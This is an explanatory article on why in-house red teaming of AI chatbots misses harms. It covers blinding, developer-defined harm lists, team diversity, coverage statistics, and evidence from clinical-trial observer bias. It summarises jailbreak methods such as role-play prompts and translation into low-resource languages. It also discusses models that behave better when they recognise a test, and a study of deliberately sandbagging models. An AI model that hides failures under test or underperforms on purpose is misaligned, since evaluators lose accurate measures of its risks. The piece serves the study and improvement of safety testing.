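# Limits of In-House AI Red Teaming: Blinding, Developer-Defined Harm Categories and Team Diversity

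## What in-house red teaming is, and three criticisms of its coverage

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a plan, an organisation or a technical system to find its faults before someone else does. In artificial intelligence, it mostly means typing requests into a system such as a chatbot to try to make it produce something it should not, like a slur or a stranger's credit card number. In-house red teaming is done by the developer's own staff, or by outsiders whom the developer hires and directs. All the major developers say they do it, and it finds real faults. Critics object to its coverage, which is the share of the harms a system can cause in use that a testing programme can find and record. They say it misses harms that the system's users would have named.

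### From war games to chatbots

The idea of red teaming is older than computing. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) traces it to the Roman Catholic Church's devil's advocates, military war games and the "tiger teams" that checked the reliability of aerospace vehicles. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) dates the name to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States.

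Computer security then borrowed the term. A security red team acts as an attacker and tries to get into a particular network or building, so there is little dispute about whether it succeeded. Such teams also examine staff and procedures as well as machines, which separates their work from penetration testing, a narrower search for weak points that an intruder could exploit.

Microsoft founded an AI red team in 2018 to test for offensive and false output as well as security flaws. Other large developers followed in 2022. Google DeepMind used a language model to write test prompts, and OpenAI asked experts to probe its image generator, DALL·E 2. Anthropic hired crowdworkers, people paid to do short online tasks, to attack its language models, and Deep Ganguli and colleagues released 38,961 of the attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). According to *Red Teaming for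 GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the British online-safety regulator, 324 crowdworkers spent eight months on that collection, while OpenAI had 50 specialists test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each.

Red teaming came to AI from security, where an attacker threatens a system. But a chatbot can harm the person using it even when there is no attacker. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people, that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

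Success also became a matter of opinion. Testers can show that they broke into a system, but reasonable people will disagree about whether a chatbot's advice on dieting is harmful. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues published by the research institute Data & Society in October 2023, argues that red teaming works well when everyone can agree that the testers have found a flaw, as with a leaked card number, and badly when people disagree about what would count as a flaw, as with "fairness".

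### One exercise from start to finish

Ofcom illustrates the steps with a fictional case. A social media service used mostly by children wants to add a chatbot that produces text and images. Before launch, it decides to test whether the chatbot will generate content that promotes eating disorders.

The service assembles a team of its own employees and one outside specialist in child safety and eating disorders. They agree on a definition of the harm, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and review past incidents on the service. Then they invent personas. One is a child who comes across the material by accident while chatting about exercise or celebrities. Another already has an eating disorder and searches with code words. The team writes prompts to fit these personas, some using known tricks such as role play, in which the user asks the model to answer as a character. A language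 model then produces variations until there are 10,000 prompts.

In a hypothetical attempt, a tester writes as a thirteen-year-old and asks the chatbot to play an older friend who gives tips for losing weight fast. The chatbot complies. A rater checks the answer against the agreed definition and marks it harmful, and the attempt goes into the record.

With 10,000 answers to get through, the fictional team leaves most of the rating to classifiers, programs that sort text or images into categories. It then works out an attack success rate:

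attack success rate = outputs rated harmful ÷ prompts entered

If the classifiers flagged 400 of the 10,000 answers, the rate would be 4%. The team also breaks down this figure and finds that the chatbot does worse with images than with text, and that role-play attacks work especially well. The service adds filters to block the role-play prompts and stronger filters on images, and holds back the chatbot until both are in place. Ofcom estimates the labour at 143 person-days, excluding computing and the cost of the fixes.

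### Who tests, who judges and who decides

That example involves two jobs. A tester probes the system to provoke harmful behaviour, and a rater judges whether an output is harmful. One person can do both, but a tester can fail by never asking the question that would have exposed a harm, while a rater can fail by seeing the harm and still passing the output. One interviewee told Ofcom that people reach a "saturation point" after about 20 hours of reviewing. Software also makes rating errors, and a developer described a classifier that mistook belly buttons for sexual content.

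Evaluations also differ in who runs them. In first-party evaluation, the developer does the testing. In second-party evaluation, the developer invites or pays outsiders to do it, as OpenAI did with specialists for GPT-4. Third-party evaluators choose their own questions, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did when it tested six popular chatbots on its own initiative.

These terms are used inconsistently. Ofcom calls both hired and self-appointed outsiders "third party", though it distinguishes between them, and *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into first and third parties only. A separate term for hired outsiders, "second party", is useful because they may have no more say over the questions than employees do. In-house red teaming therefore includes all first-party red teaming, as well as second-party red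 teaming when the developer directs the work.

### The three criticisms

In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, a short workshop paper from October 2025, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues write that in-house red teaming is "inadequate for achieving coverage" because it is "not sufficiently blinded", puts the developer's own harm categories ahead of those that users might name, or relies on "insufficiently diverse" teams.

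Blinding means withholding information from someone in a test so that it cannot bias their actions or judgments. In a drug trial, for example, the doctor assessing the patients may not know which of them got the drug. Kennedy and colleagues do not say who in a red-teaming exercise should be blind to what. They could mean that testers should not know which safeguards the developer has just added, or that raters should not know that a launch depends on the score.

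The complaint about classifications is clearer. Kennedy and colleagues object to the developer writing a test's harm list, since users might have divided the harms differently or named one the developer left out. A harm list, which research papers often call a taxonomy, is the full set of harm categories a test looks for. Each category is a named kind of harm, such as hate speech or privacy leakage.

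The paper gives no measure of diversity. Its closing argument suggests that the authors care most about having testers who know the norms and ways of speaking in the places where people will use the system, though for one of their own exercises they also recruited people from different professions, including lawyers and data scientists.

The sentence joins the three faults with "or", so the authors' criticism applies to a programme that has any one of them. A developer that recruits a diverse team has addressed only one of the three.

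Kennedy and colleagues assert these three criticisms without demonstrating them. They present them as existing critiques but cite no source for any of the three. The one reference in that sentence, to earlier work by Kennedy and Daniel Vargas Campos, supports a separate complaint that popular harm lists are too general to use in particular settings. The sentences before and after it cite Feffer and colleagues and Singh and colleagues, but for the claims that red teaming is not a complete solution and that developers should bring in public third-party testing. Several of the paper's authors also work for Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that organised the public exercises the paper recommends. The criticisms may still be right, but the support for them has to come from other sources.

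### Where the criticisms come from

A 2023 Data & Society brief by Friedler and colleagues made milder versions of the criticisms about blinding and diversity. It warned that when only a company's own engineers do the testing, the company must take extra care to include people "far enough from the creation of the system" to find "unknown unknowns", the failures nobody thought to look for. The criticism is milder because it allows that a closed team can find these failures if the company takes that care. Friedler and colleagues had also observed the public red-teaming event at the DEF CON security conference that August, where visitors attacked eight language models. They pointed out that this event shut out unknown unknowns too, because the organisers had fixed its 21 challenges in advance, even though the testing was open to the public.

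To find out what developers do in practice, Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, five by developers (two by Anthropic and one each by Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepMind) and one at DEF CON. They also sorted 104 research papers by type of risk and by method. The exercises differed in almost every respect. Some organisations ran one round of testing and others ran several. Some tested for a defined danger, such as a threat to national security, while others told testers only to look for "harmful" behaviour. Crowdsourced testers had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, while in two other cases testing lasted six or seven months before release. Specific examples of the harmful output were published for only three of the six exercises.

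Government documents meanwhile used the term as though it had a settled meaning. The Biden administration's October 2023 executive order on AI defined red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". Feffer and colleagues objected that this definition doesn't specify which risks to test for, who besides the developer should take part, or how to report the results.

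Their survey partly supports the later criticisms. Crowdworkers kept to harms that were easy to provoke, while specialists explored other risks in more depth. But the specialists also had far more time, so the difference could reflect who the testers were, how long they had, or both. According to the survey, telling testers little avoids steering them towards what the developer already suspects, but it can also produce findings with little bearing on real use. Feffer and colleagues also cite other researchers' caution that diversity is no panacea and is seldom defined, and suggest that an organiser first decide which risks matter and then ask who would recognise them.

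In the developers' favour, all six exercises exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The survey is also limited because it relies on what companies chose to disclose, and because every exercise in it dates from 2023 or earlier, which is a long time ago in this field.

Feffer and colleagues raise a concern beyond the three criticisms: an internal team has a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a release. None of the six exercises led a developer to withhold its model, though Ofcom notes that OpenAI limited the release of Voice Engine, which imitates speech, after small-scale tests. Better coverage would not address this concern, which is about what a company does with a finding.

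Later work links the harm list to the make-up of the team. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that a company planning an exercise predicts what its model will do in the world. The company uses those predictions to decide whom to recruit, which scenarios to test and what to do with the results, so a harm that nobody predicted can be missed at every stage. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a 2026 study of practitioners who build and use red-teaming datasets, similarly reports that the practitioners' idea of risk tends to leave out the context, the type of interaction and the particular user.

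### One missed harm, three explanations

In a hypothetical case, a supermarket puts a meal-planning assistant on its website. A woman who takes insulin for her diabetes asks it for a Ramadan meal plan, with nothing to eat between dawn and sunset. She writes "my sugar" where a doctor would write "diabetes". The assistant sends a plan that doesn't mention the danger of low blood sugar during the fast. The developer's red team had tested the assistant for two months without recording any failure like this.

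Perhaps the testers were not blinded to the developer's safety rule for medical questions. They knew it reacts to the word "diabetes", so they tested it with that word, saw it work and moved on. Or perhaps a tester did get such a plan out of the assistant, but the harm list offered only "medical misinformation" and "self-harm". Every sentence in the plan was true and nobody was trying to hurt herself, so the finding fit neither category. Or perhaps nobody on the team had ever fasted, or cooked for someone who does, so no one thought to ask the question.

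Each explanation calls for a different fix, and one fix may achieve nothing by itself. If the developer hires a tester who keeps Ramadan, she may well ask the question, but the harm still won't be recorded if there is no category for the answer. So when a more varied team reports nothing new, diversity may not matter, or the team may have found harms that fit no category on the developer's list.

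Kennedy and colleagues propose public testing by outsiders as a remedy for the three faults, but outside testing can have the same faults. Visitors to DEF CON worked through a fixed set of challenges, and in one of the exercises that Kennedy and colleagues describe, the organisers gave testers six risk categories to work from. Assessing each criticism therefore requires evidence on whether the fault occurs in developers' own testing and whether outside testing corrects it.

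## What coverage means and how much of it a test can show

To work out coverage, a developer would need to count both the harms its testers found and the harms they missed, and nobody has a list of the missed ones. Kennedy and colleagues describe the aim of red teaming as a view of a system's entire "harm surface", but they offer no way to measure its size. Statisticians can estimate part of what a search has missed and calculate how much reassurance to take from a test that finds no harms. Both calculations depend on who searched and what they could record.

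### Searching a list and adding to it

A test that works from a harm list can miss harms because the testers search the list badly or because the list is incomplete. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, proposes scoring these two problems separately. One score would measure search efficiency, or how thoroughly an attacker explores a fixed set of harms, attacks and settings. The other would measure how quickly evaluators find categories of harm that nobody had catalogued.

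In the supermarket example, a program could send a million prompts about "medical misinformation" and "self-harm" and find every way to elicit them without anyone learning that fasting belongs on the list. Testers might learn that from one conversation with a diabetic customer during Ramadan.

Gaikwad is replying to people who think automated red teaming makes human testers unnecessary. Some of their evidence comes from *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 400 days of data from Crucible, a website where visitors try to break the defences of language models. Most of the data came from people typing prompts by hand, but some visitors wrote programs to do it. Across 30 challenges, such as extracting a secret string that the model has instructions to protect, visitors who used a program succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6%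 for those working by hand.

Automation may not explain all of that gap. Visitors chose their own method, and those who can write an attack program may be better attackers anyway. They also made more attempts, averaging 472.5 per automated session against 8 per manual one. The researchers classed sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual, so a visitor who gave up after three prompts counted as a manual failure. In 187 of the 347 cases they counted as automated, the visitor had also worked by hand. Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, the company that built Crucible, and they recommend combining human ideas with automated search.

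For coverage, it matters more that Dreadnode decided in advance what counted as a win. Participants could not score by reporting a problem outside the 30 it had defined. The comparison therefore measures search efficiency and doesn't measure who is better at noticing a harm the list omits.

In most automated methods, the definition of harm comes from people. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts these methods by whether they use an explicit description of the harm, learn it from example data or a classifier's feedback, or do both. According to *PersonaTeaming* (2026), earlier prompt-rewriting methods mostly widened coverage across predefined categories and styles of attack. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines its "coverage score" as the number of threat categories, out of a preset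 six, in which the program gets a result. A full score therefore doesn't show whether other categories exist.

A high attack success rate also doesn't mean that a program has found many different failures. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the program may have triggered the same failure repeatedly. Some researchers now reward programs for novelty, and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several such methods. These help reduce repetition, but an attack can differ from all earlier ones and still target a harm that was already on the list.

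Gaikwad goes further and argues that automation working only from a list cannot discover that the list is missing an entry. But a program can produce new categories if someone gives it users' own complaints to sort. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a language model built a harm list from Reddit posts without starting from an existing list.

### Four places to lose a harm

A harm reaches the developer's records only if someone makes the attempt that provokes it, someone recognises the output as harmful, the harm list includes a category for it, and the judge who confirms findings accepts it.

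The earlier explanations for the missed Ramadan meal plan involved the attempt and the category, but the plan could also be missed at the other two steps. A tester might read a sensible-looking menu and see nothing wrong, or she might file it as medical misinformation and the rater might reject it because nothing in it is false.

The three criticisms of in-house testing overlap because each can affect more than one stage of a test. A team of similar people will tend to leave some harms untried and not recognize others, and raters from the same circle may discount the same harms. Harms that fit no category on the developer's list are lost, and because testers also use the list to decide what to try, they may never attempt a harm that isn't on it. Poor blinding could affect the attempt if the testers know too much, or the final judgement if the raters do.

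The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that a red team's make-up and instructions can change which risks it covers, and warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* had fixed 22 categories of harm before testing began. The study describes this as a trade-off, because preset categories keep testing focused but can lead testers to overlook unexpected harms. Practitioners who reused someone else's dataset also inherited its categories. These findings don't show how many harms are missed at each step.

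The steps do combine in a simple way. The chance that one testing session puts a particular harm on record is

chance per session = attempt × recognition × category × acceptance

where each term is the chance of getting through that step after getting through the ones before it. Say a session has a 5% chance of provoking the harm, the tester recognises it 80% of the time, the list has a category for it, and the judge accepts half of such reports. The result is 0.05 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.5, or 2%. If the list has no category and testers have no other way to report the harm, the third term is zero and so is the result. Doubling the number of attempts leaves it at zero. In practice a tester might squeeze the finding into a neighbouring category or write a note to the developer, so the chance may be small instead of zero.

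### A team that can find half the harms

In an invented example, a system can cause ten harms, all equally important. The team can find and record five of them, each with a 2% chance per session. It has no chance of recording the other five. After *n* sessions, the chance that the team still hasn't recorded a particular one of its five is 0.98ⁿ, so on average

coverage = 0.5 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ)

That comes to 32% after 50 sessions, 43% after 100 and 49% after 200. It never passes 50%.

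Half the harms would still be unfound, but the testing would look like a success to the team. The second hundred sessions would add less than one new harm on average, so a manager could reasonably conclude that there was little left to find.

If better tools doubled the chance of finding each findable harm in a session to 4%, coverage after 100 sessions would rise from 43% to 49%. If the developer instead made a sixth harm findable at the original 2%, by hiring someone or adding a harm category, coverage would reach 52% and could eventually approach 60%. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) similarly says that repeating a red-teaming exercise does not necessarily increase coverage if the organisers assemble the team in the same way.

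Early in testing, doubling the chance per session raises coverage more than including the sixth harm does. After only 20 sessions, coverage is 17%. Doubling the chance would have made it 28%, while including the sixth harm would have made it only 20%. So the critics' complaints matter most for a developer that has already tested a great deal, and one that has hardly tested may do better to test more.

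The example also gives every harm the same weight, but real harms differ in how often they occur and how badly they hurt people. Coverage of 50% might be acceptable if the five missed harms were all mild rudeness, but it would not be if one of them could kill a customer.

### Estimating the kinds nobody has reported

A real team doesn't know how many harms there are to find. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many butterfly species they haven't caught. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) credits Fisher, Corbet and Williams with showing that the rare species in a catch hold information about the missing ones. If many species turn up only once, there are probably more that haven't been caught.

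I. J. Good turned this into an estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is

kinds seen exactly once ÷ total findings

Suppose a red team has 200 accepted findings that fall into 40 kinds, of which 18 turned up once and 9 turned up twice. The estimated chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is 18 ÷ 200, or 9%. This is because 18 of the 200 findings are the only ones of their kind. If one of the 200 is removed at random, there is a 9% chance that the other 199 include none of its kind, in which case it would have been new.

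A second estimate, Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, concerns how many kinds there are:

kinds seen + (kinds seen once)² ÷ (2 × kinds seen twice)

In this example, Chao's estimate is 40 + 18² ÷ 18, or 58 kinds. The reasoning starts from a simple case in which each rare kind turns up λ times on average in 200 findings. The numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice should then be roughly in the proportion 1 : λ : λ²/2. Eighteen kinds seen once and nine seen twice fit λ = 1, which implies that another 18 kinds have not turned up. If some kinds are rarer than others, the true number will tend to be higher, so statisticians treat Chao's figure as a lower bound. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) also describes it this way. The two estimates agree, since 18 unseen kinds, each with a 1-in-200 chance of turning up in a given finding, have a combined chance of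 9%.

Both are rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee, proved by McAllester and Ortiz, on how far a Good–Turing estimate can be from the true value. For 200 findings and 95% confidence, it allows an error of about 36 percentage points in either direction. That is the worst case, and the usual error is much smaller. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) simulated software with 20 equally common bugs. After 50 bug reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true figure averaged 7.7%. They recommend the estimate as a cautious upper bound, but it is cautious only on average and fell below the true figure in about 43% of their simulated samples of that size.

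The answer also depends on what counts as a kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies both estimates to a different problem, notes that a sorting method that treats paraphrases as distinct will inflate the number of things seen once. Suppose a stricter editor decides that 6 of the 18 one-off kinds in the red-team example are variants of common ones. The Good–Turing estimate falls from 9% to 6% and the Chao1 estimate from 58 kinds to 42, without any further testing.

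The estimate can also mislead if developers recalculate it after every session and stop when they like the answer, because they may stop after a run of sessions that happened to show few new failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure that remains valid however often the developer checks it. The researchers tried it on records of about 5,000 sessions in which people used AI coding agents, with the failures sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to certify that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure.

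None of these methods can detect a harm that the team would never report. In the earlier example, once the team has recorded each of its five findable harms several times, no harm has been seen only once, so Good–Turing estimates a 0% chance of finding a new one and Chao1 estimates a total of five, although there are ten. The other five do not appear in the counts, so no formula based on those counts can detect them.

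The underlying assumption is that findings are like random draws from this team's habits. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas draw a similar contrast with fuzzing, in which a program feeds software random input. The same fraction, calculated from a fuzzer's results, describes what the fuzzer is likely to hit, and it describes what users are likely to hit only if the reports come from users. Li and colleagues allow test tasks to differ from real ones, but the developer must know how much more common each task is in real use than in testing, and that ratio must have an upper limit. The ratio is infinite for a request that customers make and testers never do. Their guarantee also requires that every true failure has some chance of a reliable check, which rules out a rater who always passes a certain kind of harm.

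The 9% means that if the same people keep testing with the same list and the same judges, about one in eleven of their next findings should be new. A high figure is a good reason to keep testing, but a low one may only mean that this team has run out of ideas.

### The same requests in six languages

Gaikwad tried to show that harms escape a standard test. Gaikwad drew 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests written in English, and had software translate each into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. All six versions went to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, and a second model labelled the responses safe or unsafe. Gaikwad then dropped 25 requests for copyrighted text, because the model failed to reproduce song lyrics in Yoruba for lack of fluency, which is unrelated to safety.

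In English, none of the 75 remaining requests drew an unsafe response. In the other five languages, 35 of 375 (9.3%) did, ranging from 5 in Tagalog to 8 each in Swahili and Bengali. Requests that came with background text drew the most, 24 out of 125. Gaikwad reports a probability of 0.0013 of seeing a gap this large if English and the other languages were equally risky.

That calculation treats the 375 prompts as separate trials, but they are 75 requests translated into five languages. A request that fails in Hindi may well fail in Bengali too, and given the totals for each language, as few as ten requests could account for all 35 failures. Even allowing for this, the gap between English and the other languages is unlikely to be due to chance. If language made no difference, a request that failed in only one of the six languages would fail in English one time in six. If all 35 failures came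 from different requests, the chance that none was in English would be (5/6)³⁵, or about 0.2%. The chance would be lower if some requests failed in several languages.

The labels are a more serious weakness. If the rating model wrongly flagged 9% of safe responses in the other languages and none in English, those errors alone would produce the whole result. Gaikwad acknowledges that nobody checked for this, and that no Yoruba speaker read the six responses behind one of the highest rates, 24% for Yoruba requests with background text. Translation errors seem to matter less, because keeping only the prompts on which two translation programs roughly agreed changed no language's rate by more than 2.4 points.

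Even if every label is right, the probe tests only part of Gaikwad's argument. All 75 requests came from HarmBench's list, and translating a fixed list cannot reveal a category that the list lacks. Gaikwad includes languages and settings in what a test should specify, so in that sense English-only testing is incomplete. But it would miss these harms because nobody tried the requests in Yoruba, and the probe provides no evidence about harms that nobody has named. The probe also took only two hours on a laptop, and software did all the searching once a person had decided to try other languages.

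Other evidence in the paper has similar limits. Gaikwad cites Singhania and colleagues (2025), who found up to 195% more safety failures in long non-English conversations than in single English prompts. That comparison changes both language and conversation length, so it can't separate their effects. The paper supports its larger claim, that outsiders notice what insiders leave out, mainly with precedents from cryptography and medicine.

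Developers could also learn about the harms they missed and fix them after release, which Gaikwad considers the strongest objection. In 2023, Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by using other languages. Gaikwad takes the much lower rate in the new probe as a sign that such fixes work, although the two studies tested different models. But databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news, so a family harmed by bad advice in Yoruba is less likely to appear in them.

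### What a clean result is worth

Developers often report that a test found nothing. How reassuring that should be depends on how common the harm would be if it existed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out this relationship.

Take two possibilities. In the worse one, the system gives a harmful response to a share *p* of the test prompts. In the better one, the share is *q*, which is half as large. If the responses are independent, the chance of *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ in the worse case and (1 − *q*)ⁿ in the better case. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, the number by which a clean result should multiply the odds that the system is the worse one:

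likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*)]ⁿ

Kaur applies this to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public test called AdvBench, with harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. The chance of a clean result is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, a ratio of 0.77. A clean result is therefore very weak evidence for the lower rate, and someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should reduce the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

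The same test is far more useful for more common harms. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, so the chance of the worse case falls from 50% to 7%. Kaur therefore disagrees with critics who consider such tests close to worthless.

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that one result can shift the odds within a given budget. The most reassuring result possible is a clean one on as many prompts as the budget allows. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds of the worse case only if the harm rate in that case is above roughly 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for rarer harms, developers should stop asking for bigger tests of this kind and look for another kind of evidence.

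These figures assume that every prompt is an independent trial, but test writers often write prompts as variations on a template. If each template has 25 variants and the responses to them are only mildly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, according to Kaur's correction.

A clean result also applies only to the kinds of prompts in the test. In principle, a harm could arise only from requests that customers make all the time but testers almost never make. Without some reason to think that the two sets of requests are alike, a clean test therefore puts no limit on harm in use. Kaur compared two public tests with 9,089 real first messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The real messages were ordinary ones, however, and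 the test prompts may be closer to what determined attackers send.

A skilled human team can do much better than a fixed set of prompts. Kaur imagines a testing campaign that would expose the fault 90% of the time in a dangerous system and raise a false alarm 10% of the time in an acceptable one. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the system is dangerous fall to a ninth of their previous value. At a harm rate of 0.1%, matching that reduction would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses. But a campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert types, because each prompt depends on the response to the last.

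The formula also applies to harms that a team cannot record. If its testers would never ask for a Ramadan meal plan, their chance of reporting a dangerous one is zero whether or not the assistant produces such plans. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a clean result should not change anyone's belief about whether the assistant produces them, however many campaigns the team runs.

Developers can measure coverage of harms that somebody has already thought of by giving the red team a model known to have the fault and recording how often the team reports it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models, but that almost none of the laboratories publish how often their teams report the fault.

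## Blinding: what testers, raters and developers should not know

The blinding that Kennedy and colleagues find lacking could take four forms. Testers could be kept from knowing who made the model, raters from knowing which model wrote an answer, and developers from knowing the questions. The model could also be kept from detecting that it is being tested. Each form prevents a different bias, and a test can have one without the others.

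### Four kinds of blinding

A tester who knows that a model comes from a careful company may expect to find little and give up early. Hiding the maker and version keeps such expectations from affecting how hard she looks, which is why IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) used codenames for its models. Hiding the safeguards also keeps her from checking the filter she has heard about and neglecting the rest of the system.

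A rater who knows that an answer came from a new version of the model, which her colleagues spent a month fixing, may hope the fixes worked and judge a borderline answer leniently. Medical researchers call this observer bias or detection bias. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* links it to the Pygmalion effect, in which investigators looking for a particular response interpret the result as the one they expected. Removing the model's name, version and safeguard settings from each answer gives the rater less reason to hope for a particular result.

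Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that a developer who knows the test cases can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Keeping the prompts secret from the people who train the model prevents this. An in-house team will find that hard, because part of its job is to tell those people what to fix, and a prompt they have trained on is no longer a fair test. Secrecy is impossible when the prompts are public. There is no evidence that Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on the public HarmBench requests, but if it did, that would help explain why none of them drew an unsafe response in English in Gaikwad's probe while some of the translations did.

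A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that one strength of testing by queries alone is that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but that guarantee fails if the model can tell a tester from a customer. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 4% of a certain kind of request, but gives none when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the test prompts, the measured rate will be 2%, and if it recognises nine in ten, 0.4%. Kaur found that test prompts resemble one another far more than they resemble real messages, which suggests one way a model could recognise a test. Prompts drawn from real conversations should be harder to spot. The recognition rate may differ between models and between tests, so a developer would have to measure it each time to know how far to trust a low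 score.

### Independence, secrecy and access

Blinding concerns what a person knows during a test, while independence concerns who employs her and who can punish her for an unwelcome answer. An employee who rates unlabelled answers is blinded but not independent, and even an independent consultant is unblinded if she has read the developer's list of recent fixes.

Blinding withholds information from particular people until they have finished their work, though someone always has access to it. It differs from secrecy, which keeps information from competitors or the public, often permanently. A company can refuse to explain how it tested a model and still have let its raters know which answers came from the version it wanted to launch.

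A tester with black-box access can only send requests to a system and read its answers, but she may still know the model's name and every filter on it.

The blinding rules in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) covered the history of the models being tested, so testers could follow them with or without access to the models' inner workings. One team prepared models, some of which were "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities, and a second team had to work out which ones. The organisers did not let the second team learn which models were rigged, how the first team had rigged them or what data it had used. The second team was also not allowed to try to deduce which original models the rigged ones came from, and anyone who thought they had seen any of this information had to say so. The team could, however, try different detection methods on the same model and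 compare it with a weak model they knew to be harmless.

### What insiders know and what it does to them

The critics argue that people inside a company miss some harms and discount others because they know what the company has fixed and what result it wants, and this knowledge affects where they search and how they judge.

The claim that testers are biased by what they know is plausible for employees who work alongside the people who built the safeguards, but less so for hired outsiders. Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that companies had given outside testers of the leading systems black-box access and a few documents, such as model cards (short descriptions of a model). Those testers may have known too little to be biased by it. This is difficult to check for a particular exercise because, as Feffer and colleagues found, there are no standards for what a developer should disclose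 about its red teaming.

Knowing how a safeguard works can also improve a tester's search. In the supermarket example, a tester who knows which word sets off the safety rule might try "my sugar" or "my insulin pump" instead. She may be more likely to do so if her manager rewards her for getting round the safeguard rather than for confirming that it works. No published study appears to have compared what blinded and unblinded red teams find in the same AI system, so the critics' claim about searching is untested.

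A rater who knows which version she is rating has a reason to favour it only if she cares about the result. If her bonus depends on a launch, she has a reason to pass a doubtful answer. If she is rating her own attacks and is paid for each success, she has a reason to call a harmless answer harmful. Unblinded rating can therefore exaggerate harms as well as hide them. The best measurements of how much not blinding raters distorts their judgement come from medicine.

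### Two assessors, the same patients

Some randomised clinical trials use two kinds of assessor to judge how patients have done, one who knows which treatment each patient received and one who doesn't. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected trials in which both kinds had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. It obtained usable results from 21 trials with 4,391 patients. Both assessors had judged every patient in 13 of these trials and most patients in the other eight, so differences between patients cannot explain much of the disagreement between assessors.

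For each trial, the researchers calculated the odds of failure with the new treatment divided by the odds of failure without it. They did this once with each assessor's verdicts and compared the two:

ratio of odds ratios = unblinded odds ratio ÷ blinded odds ratio

A result below 1 means the treatment looked better to the unblinded assessor. The average was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). So if blinded assessors put a treatment's odds ratio at 0.80, a modest benefit, unblinded assessors would on average put it at about 0.51 and conclude that the treatment roughly halved the odds of failure.

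The raw failure counts are closer to red teaming, where everyone is looking for failures. Unblinded assessors recorded 984 failures, 26% fewer than the 1,335 that blinded assessors recorded. Some of that gap may have other causes, because every trial had at least one possible confounder, such as one assessor examining a wound while the other looked at a photograph. Unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures among patients who did not get the new treatment and 35% fewer among those who did. The difference between those two figures is better evidence than the overall gap that knowing the treatment changed the verdicts.

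The bias was also easy to overlook. In a typical trial, the two assessors agreed on 78% of patients, and changing the verdict on only 3% of patients would have removed the bias. A developer therefore can't rule out bias by showing that its raters usually agree. Changing a few verdicts in a hundred could also matter a great deal in a test where only a few answers in a hundred are harmful.

Similar reviews covered other kinds of outcome. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* pooled 16 trials with 2,854 patients and found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 68%, though the confidence interval ran from 14% to 230%. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* quotes a ratio of 0.73 for outcomes measured as the time until an event.

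The ratio varied widely around the average, from 0.02 to 14.4 in the 21 trials with yes-or-no outcomes. In six of those trials, the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones. Nobody could therefore use the average of 0.64 to correct the result of a single trial, let alone a red-teaming exercise.

### Trials that found no effect

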